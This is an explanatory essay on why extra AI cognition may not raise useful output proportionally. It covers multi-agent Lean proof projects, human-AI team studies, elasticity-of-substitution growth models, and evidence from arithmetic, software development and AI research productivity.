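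The company Axiom Math used a team of agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Many results in the Stacks Project build on earlier ones, and Axiom wasn't sure at first that its agents could keep all the connections intact. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes a staff member who says Axiom set up only a partial hierarchy and agents found tasks for themselves.

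Translating a proof into Lean suits a team of agents unusually well. Once the statements are fixed, one agent can prove a theorem while others use it as though it were already proved. Lean checks every piece, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed to the rest, and the agents don't have to vote on which proofs are correct. Lean could have bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Copies of a model, by contrast, tend to share the same errors.

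*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated the Fermat proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, and used a third as many tokens. If the first team had about 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the second team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had already proved.

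*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, describes how the agents organised themselves. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up tables in a shared database for tasks, plans and notes. It gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the groups had proved three statements, so the lead agent put off the 47 that looked hardest and moved almost all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest statement, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, at under 1%. About 750 agents eventually split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it in the 29th hour, 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

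If the curve fitted by Kim and colleagues held for a team of this size, 1,000 agents would need about 400,000 turns for a job that takes one agent seven. This estimate goes far beyond the data, which come from teams of only a few agents, but it shows why such a team can't work by discussion. The 1,000 agents mostly left notes and claimed tasks in the database, which takes each agent about the same effort however many others there are. Large teams can still overload their hardware. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

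All of these projects started from proofs that people had already found. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. It is a huge amount of useful work, done in days instead of years. AI has also found new proofs, but that work is harder to divide among a team when nobody knows which smaller statements would lead to a proof.

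### People and AI together

Teams of people and AI have often done worse than one of their members alone, even though people and models make different mistakes, which ought to give a mixed team an advantage over a team of copies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

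According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations of people and AI did best when the people were better at the task than the AI, and when the task was to create something. They often did worse when the task was to make a decision, such as whether a document is genuine. Most of the experiments tested decisions, and nearly all used systems older than the current language models, so the average result is mainly of historical interest.

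The reason for the shortfall probably still applies. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI is right about 90 and a person about 80. Both are right in 73, only the AI in 17, only the person in 7, and neither in 3. Someone who always knew whom to trust would get 97 right. A person who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get about 85, fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right side in more than 17 of the 24 cases where exactly one of them is right.

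That becomes harder as models improve. Suppose the AI is now right in 98 cases, and the person is right in just one case that the AI gets wrong. There are then 20 cases where exactly one of them is right, and choosing the right answer in 19 of those only matches the AI alone.

A trial of medical diagnosis by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in October 2024, shows how far people can fall short of this. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by those without it, although GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%. The written cases left out examining and talking with the patient, where doctors would have had more to contribute.

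Creative work looks more promising, although the best-known recent experiment didn't test the AI alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with one person without AI, a pair without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, one person with AI did 0.37 better, and a pair with AI did 0.39 better. Adding a colleague therefore improved the results of someone who already had AI by only 0.02 standard deviations.

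## Why more cognition may not yield proportionally more useful work

Extra copies of a model can add very little useful work if the work also needs something that isn't increasing, such as human decisions, laboratory equipment or time. How much they add depends on how easily machine work can replace whatever is scarce.

### A formula for two inputs

Let H and M again stand for human and machine work. A standard formula for what they produce together is

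Y = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The two inputs have equal weight, and Y is 1 when both are 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, buyers who want the most for their money raise the ratio of machine to human work by about σ%. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ doesn't depend on the amount of either input. When σ = 1, it becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas formula, Y = √(HM).

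The table keeps H at 1 and lets M grow.

| Elasticity | Total when M = 10 | Total when M = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 | none |

The last row is half the simple sum of H and M, which the argument for a surge assumes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in machine work only doubles the total. For example, if a person has to approve every page at a translation agency where machines translate instantly, the agency's output depends on how fast people can read, and buying more machines doesn't increase it.

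When the elasticity is above 1, machines can take over most of the work as they get cheaper, so the total eventually grows almost as fast as machine capacity. Suppose M starts equal to human cognition and grows 25-fold a year. With perfect substitution, the total grows 13-fold in the first year and 24-fold in the second. At an elasticity of 0.5, it grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 4% in the second, and hardly at all after that.

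When the elasticity is below 1, the formula gives a total of zero if M is zero, even though people got a great deal done before there were computers. This happens because the formula assigns machines a fixed part of the work that nobody else can do. In practice, people hand over more jobs as machines improve, and a realistic model has to include that.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the best-known case for a low elasticity. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps "weak links" because they limit total output however much the other steps improve.

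Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of the economy. Production consists of many tasks. Within any one task, a machine can replace a person completely if it is good enough. But the tasks can't easily replace each other, and the elasticity between them is 0.3. If some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

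(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that those tasks now earn. Software earns about 2%. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that cognitive work earns a third of national income. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by 18% at their preferred elasticity, by 50% at 0.5 and more than threefold at 0.75.

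These calculations assume that the replaced office workers all stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 18%, assuming that the other two thirds of income is split equally between physical labour and capital. The 48% figure is optimistic, because many office workers would probably be less good at those jobs than the people already doing them.

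The calculation also shows that total intelligence can grow much more than economic output. If machines could substitute perfectly for people in every cognitive task, the total amount of cognitive labour would surge. Output could still rise by only a fifth or a half, because people would want meals, houses and nursing, which also require physical work.

#### How good the evidence for a low elasticity is

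Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks mainly on studies of how easily capital in general replaces labour. One review of those studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks.

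They also look at the share of business income going to computers and related equipment, which rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had grown enormously. We would expect this if the elasticity is below 1. However, the same model implies that the share would rise again if computers took over many new tasks, so its past decline is weak evidence about AI that can do much more than earlier software.

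In their history of automation, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they used for the old ones, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The data are the weak point, since they came from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks each sector had automated, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". Its answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

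Running more copies of an AI model is like improving machines on tasks they already do, whereas a more capable model can take on new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in its model of AI research, where greater efficiency increases the research output of each chip and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Most of the estimated 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort comes from running models of fixed ability more efficiently. Weak links limit this kind of progress most.

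#### How long the last links hold

Growth in output then depends on the tasks that machines can't do yet. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and could never do the other 5%. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, such as running a kindergarten or caring for someone with dementia. If machines eventually learn every task, growth becomes explosive.

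Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. In this scenario, the economy grows at almost the same rate for about 75 years whether or not the last tasks are ever automated. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, simulated growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

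Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. But much of it may be about how soon automation will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, partly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Someone who accepts the whole theory of weak links can still expect a surge if they think machines will soon be able to do nearly everything.

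### Marginal returns to intelligence

Some of the weak links in research aren't human tasks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, borrows an idea from economics to describe them. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

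He lists several things that could limit those returns:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly more intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
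- Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and clinical trials have to protect patients.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei thinks these limits will be severe at first but ease over time, as researchers use intelligence to get around most of them. For example, they might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. If so, the elasticity would be low over a year and higher over a decade, which would make an abrupt jump in useful work less likely than a rapid rise over several years.

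Because of these limits, he expects the millions of fast copies mentioned earlier, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, to speed up progress in biology only about tenfold, achieving in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise have taken 50 to 100. He is open to even 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Many experiments can run at once, but a minimum number must be done one after another, and each takes time.

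Tenfold is still a lot, and Amodei gives reasons to think that biology has been short of talent. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

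Better ideas can also shorten the waiting. Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug that works very well needs less testing. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse go further than Amodei and apply the idea to technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a simple model of how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. The model has two kinds of diminishing returns:

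- Researchers who work at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes"). With 100 times the effort, progress in the same year is only about 30 times as fast.
- Easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work ("fishing out"). Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

In symbols, if A is the level of technology and S is research effort,

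growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ = 0.75 stands for duplication, β = 2.4 for the growing difficulty of discoveries, and α is a constant. If effort grows by 4% a year, as it has in the past, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

To make progress ten times as fast, S^0.75 has to become ten times as large, so effort has to rise about 21.5-fold at once. After that, easy discoveries run out ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by roughly 620. The earlier figure of 600 is for a different quantity. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in ten years.

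If AI research effort overtakes human research effort and keeps growing 25-fold a year, it will become 620 times as large in about two years. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative fivefold rate, that would take about four years. They calculate that ten years at the fivefold rate would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The conclusion holds even if duplication is much worse than they assume. The table repeats the calculation with other values of λ and the same past growth.

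| λ | Speed-up from doubling research effort | Increase in effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0x | 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.7x | 620-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 2,900-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.2x | 290,000-fold |

The conservative case supplies a ten-million-fold increase, far more than any row requires. However, every row assumes that research needs only thinking.

#### Adding laboratories to the model

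MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs experiments, equipment and physical labour, and that extra thinking becomes less useful when these don't keep up. They offer two main replies.

Their first reply is that overall progress is an average over many fields, so the slowest fields don't determine it. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, large enough advances in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress. This is a good answer about how much people and machines will discover, but it works less well for the value of the discoveries, since advances in mathematics are a poor substitute for a cancer drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that a field which becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, which reduces its weight in the average.

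The other reply is that abundant thought would let researchers learn more from each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the best possible experiments and analysing their results. AI researchers could also re-use old data or replace some experiments with simulations. People would have strong reasons to build more laboratories too, at first with human workers, whom AI scientists might manage, and later with robots.

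In a footnote, the paper adds physical inputs to its model using the Cobb–Douglas formula. It holds those inputs fixed and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of research spending goes on labour. To produce the same progress, the initial increase in cognitive effort then has to be 3.7 times larger, and its later growth about 43% faster. The total increase needed over the decade is roughly 7,400-fold. The paper allows for 10,000-fold, and its conservative case still supplies a thousand times as much.

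But Cobb–Douglas has an elasticity of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely many AI researchers using today's laboratories could make research only about 2.5 times as fast. Fitting a century of progress into a decade without more physical inputs would require an elasticity above roughly 0.84, even with unlimited AI researchers. Their case therefore depends much more on the elasticity, or on how fast people and robots can build laboratories, than on the growth of AI research effort.

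Another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, considers the possibility that researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. The speed of research would then grow with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times as much effort would make research only 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption, especially once discoveries also get harder.

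### Researchers and chips inside AI companies

A sudden rise in machine capacity is most likely to come from AI research, through the software feedback loop mentioned earlier. The scarce input would be computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers can replace it.

More researchers might choose and design experiments so well that they need fewer of them, or they might just wait longer for a chance to test their ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress on a fixed stock of chips can become explosive if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1 and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Below 1, an explosion would require each advance to make the next one so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could have started an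 explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that time. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can replace staff fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

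They then tried a different measure. AI models have become much bigger, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one. So they counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

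Neither estimate is solid. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research computing as on training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, although one is above 1 and the other is below it.

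It may matter more whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to learn from smaller models doesn't change. If AIs were much better at this than people, or kept improving, the number of useful experiments could grow without new chips.

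More recent work hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on a computing bottleneck as mixed. It expresses more confidence that the growing difficulty of finding improvements wouldn't alone stop an explosion after full automation. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put a measure of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Anything above 1 means that growth in the AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty.

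*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour. All three uses need chips, so a company that can't buy more chips must take some from experiments or training to run more AI researchers, unless its software becomes more efficient.

### What eight times as much code is worth

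Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI had increased researchers' output. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI agents arrived, and that AI had helped only with the coding. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, producing eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this "researcher uplift", meaning that AI is as useful as making everyone work 2.8 times as fast.

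One would expect the answer to depend heavily on the elasticity between coding and other work, such as choosing experiments and discussing results. Kwa found that it hardly does:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |
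| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.1x |

Researchers' output rises by about the same factor whether the elasticity is low or high, because they can change how they spend their time. When the elasticity is low, extra code soon loses its value, so sensible researchers spend less time coding. They could produce eight times as much code in less time only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them many more hours for everything else. When the elasticity is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

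The near-perfect balance is partly a coincidence. Around an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel exactly if code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. If it had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 7.1 at 1 and 13.5 at 2. So the elasticity will matter a lot if agents go on to write far more code.

Kwa also uses the figures to rule out a very low elasticity. If coding and other work couldn't replace each other at all, even infinitely fast coding would only have doubled the amount of code. He doubts that coding is more than 23 times as fast, or that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, which puts the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. Jones and Tonetti's estimate is lower, at 0.3, but it covers every task in the economy. Even at 0.5, AI that helped only with coding could never multiply a researcher's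 output by more than four.

#### From faster researchers to faster research

If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research speeds up by less than that, because they also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on the researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make research about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

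This would explain why Anthropic could say in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though its researchers were getting much more done. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is also close to Kwa's figure. But the rate of improvement partly depends on how fast the company added chips, so this is only a loose check.

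Kwa sees three plausible ways in which the true uplift could be lower than 2.8:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.8 reduces the 8-fold rise to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2.
- Researchers may be producing code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.
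- They may be spending too much time on coding because it has become more fun. In the same period, METR found that developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The wordiness of AI code probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Code output was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times within two quarters. Kwa doubts that newer models are much wordier than the ones before them. When he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, he got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. But if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise to 3.2. In Anthropic's survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output from AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa's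 final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush argued that no single measure can show what is happening at this early stage, and gave more weight to the possible problems. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code output has risen only about 2.7-fold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey of its own research staff.

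The disagreement is partly about whether researchers use their time well. Kwa assumes that they do, and concludes that so much extra code must be valuable. Someone who doubts that coding can replace other research work could conclude from the same figures that researchers are writing too much code. Records of how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help, but they wouldn't show whether that division makes sense.

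The scarce input can also change as AI improves. Anthropic expects human review to slow its work if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A software developer who read Kwa's estimate reported a different bottleneck. Agents let the developer's team test many more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

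## What happened where machines already supply more capacity than people

Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the 1950s or 1960s. In the past two years they have begun to do much of the work in programming, AI research and mathematics. Machine capacity surged in all four fields, but so far useful output has clearly surged only in mathematics.

### Arithmetic

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found that computer performance had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. The highest figure is 45 times the lowest, so even arithmetic has no single agreed unit of performance.

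Almost all of this gain came after 1940. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated the improvement over the century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55% a year, which shortened the doubling time from 30 years to 19 months.

Finding out when machines overtook people also requires an estimate of the world's computing capacity. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* that all general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. If each of the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007 had done one simple sum a second without resting, machines would still have had about a billion times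 their capacity.

Tracing that growth of 58% a year backwards suggests that machines matched people's capacity for arithmetic in about 1960. Three billion people doing a sum every second would then have managed 3 billion a second. The true date was probably a few years later, because matching that figure would have taken 30,000 computers doing 100,000 operations a second each, and the computers of 1960 were probably fewer and mostly slower.

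Very few people spent their days calculating. Suppose instead that ten million clerks and engineers each did one sum every ten seconds, eight hours a day. Averaged over 24 hours, that makes about 330,000 sums a second. ENIAC, a computer finished in 1945, could do 5,000 additions a second, so 67 ENIACs would have matched them. On this assumption, machines probably took the lead in the mid-1950s. If adding machines had made the clerks ten times as fast, computers would have taken the lead about five years later.

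So the date falls between 1955 and 1965 even under quite different assumptions. With machine capacity growing 58% a year and the human population 2%, the machine share would have taken about ten years to go from 10% to 90%. The total of human and machine arithmetic therefore rose slowly at first and then by more than half every year, as the argument for a surge predicts.

Economic output did not make a similar jump. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century after World War II. From 1973 to the mid-1990s, when machines did practically all of the world's arithmetic, it grew about half as fast. Growth returned to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell to around 1.5% for the next 15 years.

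Slower progress in computing can't have started the latest slowdown in productivity growth. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, 2023) tracks the cost of computation, including newer types of chip and computing rented over the internet. That cost fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the fall slowed. Productivity growth had already slowed in many countries about ten years earlier.

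A simpler explanation is that arithmetic was never a large part of people's work. If it took up 1% of all working time, machines that did it for free would raise output by about 1% once the clerks had found other jobs. Any further gain had to come from new uses for calculation. There have been many, from weather forecasts to video calls, but the billionth calculation is worth far less than the first. Some of the benefits are also free to users, so national output doesn't include them.

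Arithmetic also shows how much the unit matters. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2011), Hilbert and López put the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain at 10^17 a second, which they described as in the same ballpark as the number of instructions that all the world's general-purpose computers could carry out. Dividing the instructions per second by the nerve impulses per second gives the computers of 2007 the signalling capacity of 64 people, although they had a billion times humanity's capacity for arithmetic.

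### Software

Programming is a better test because it is skilled mental work and machines now do much of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete whole tasks on their own.

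Developers on GitHub save their work in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request so that colleagues can check the changes and merge them into the project. They occasionally publish a release, which is a version for people to use. The table shows how much each kind of activity grew among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools.

| Activity | Multiple of its earlier level |
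|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The measured gain from machine cognition shrinks at every step towards a finished product, from a 17-fold increase in lines of code to a 30% increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same weak-link theory that Jones applies to the whole economy. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, merge it and decide when to publish it. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

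They then checked whether anyone was using the extra software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. It's unclear from the data whether this is because the extra apps aren't very good, or because people need time to discover them.

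None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The two groups had followed the same trend before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But a developer might adopt an agent because a big project is about to start, in which case some of the extra code would have appeared anyway.

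The number of releases may also understate what developers achieve. One release can contain more improvements than the last, and many companies update a website several times a day without publishing a release. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The gain in useful software could well be higher than 30%, though it would have to be far higher to match the growth in code.

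#### One company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the records of 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

The firm reached that point in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

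Over the same period, the share that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. If that share applies to the average developer, AI wrote about 40 of the 44 monthly pull requests and people wrote about four, down from 21. The argument for a surge depends on human output staying the same while machines add to it. Here people stopped doing most of the old work and spent their time directing and checking machines, so output doubled instead of tripling.

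Spending on AI rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly bill for Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If the spending caused the whole rise in pull requests, each doubling of the bill bought about 13% more of them.

The main shortage was of code reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the rest. The steady rate of reversals suggests that quality didn't collapse, but that rate doesn't reflect bugs that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

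It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and got a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They argue that the stricter methods wrongly count gains from growing use of AI as general changes over time. That seems likely, but the size of the effect is still uncertain because the estimates differ so much.

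The firm was also unusually well suited to AI, since it set no limit on spending and much of its code was recent. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The gain in older projects was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Earlier evidence shows an even wider gap between machines' share of the work and the growth in output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, productivity had risen by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, and all of the gain went to experienced programmers.

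### AI research

AI research matters more to the question of a sudden jump than the other cases do, because of the software feedback loop. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI began running for more hours than researchers worked. The best evidence on whether research sped up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data that autumn.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

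METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. The company buying more chips would have been the obvious explanation other than AI doing more of the research. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is much less certain. If it is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

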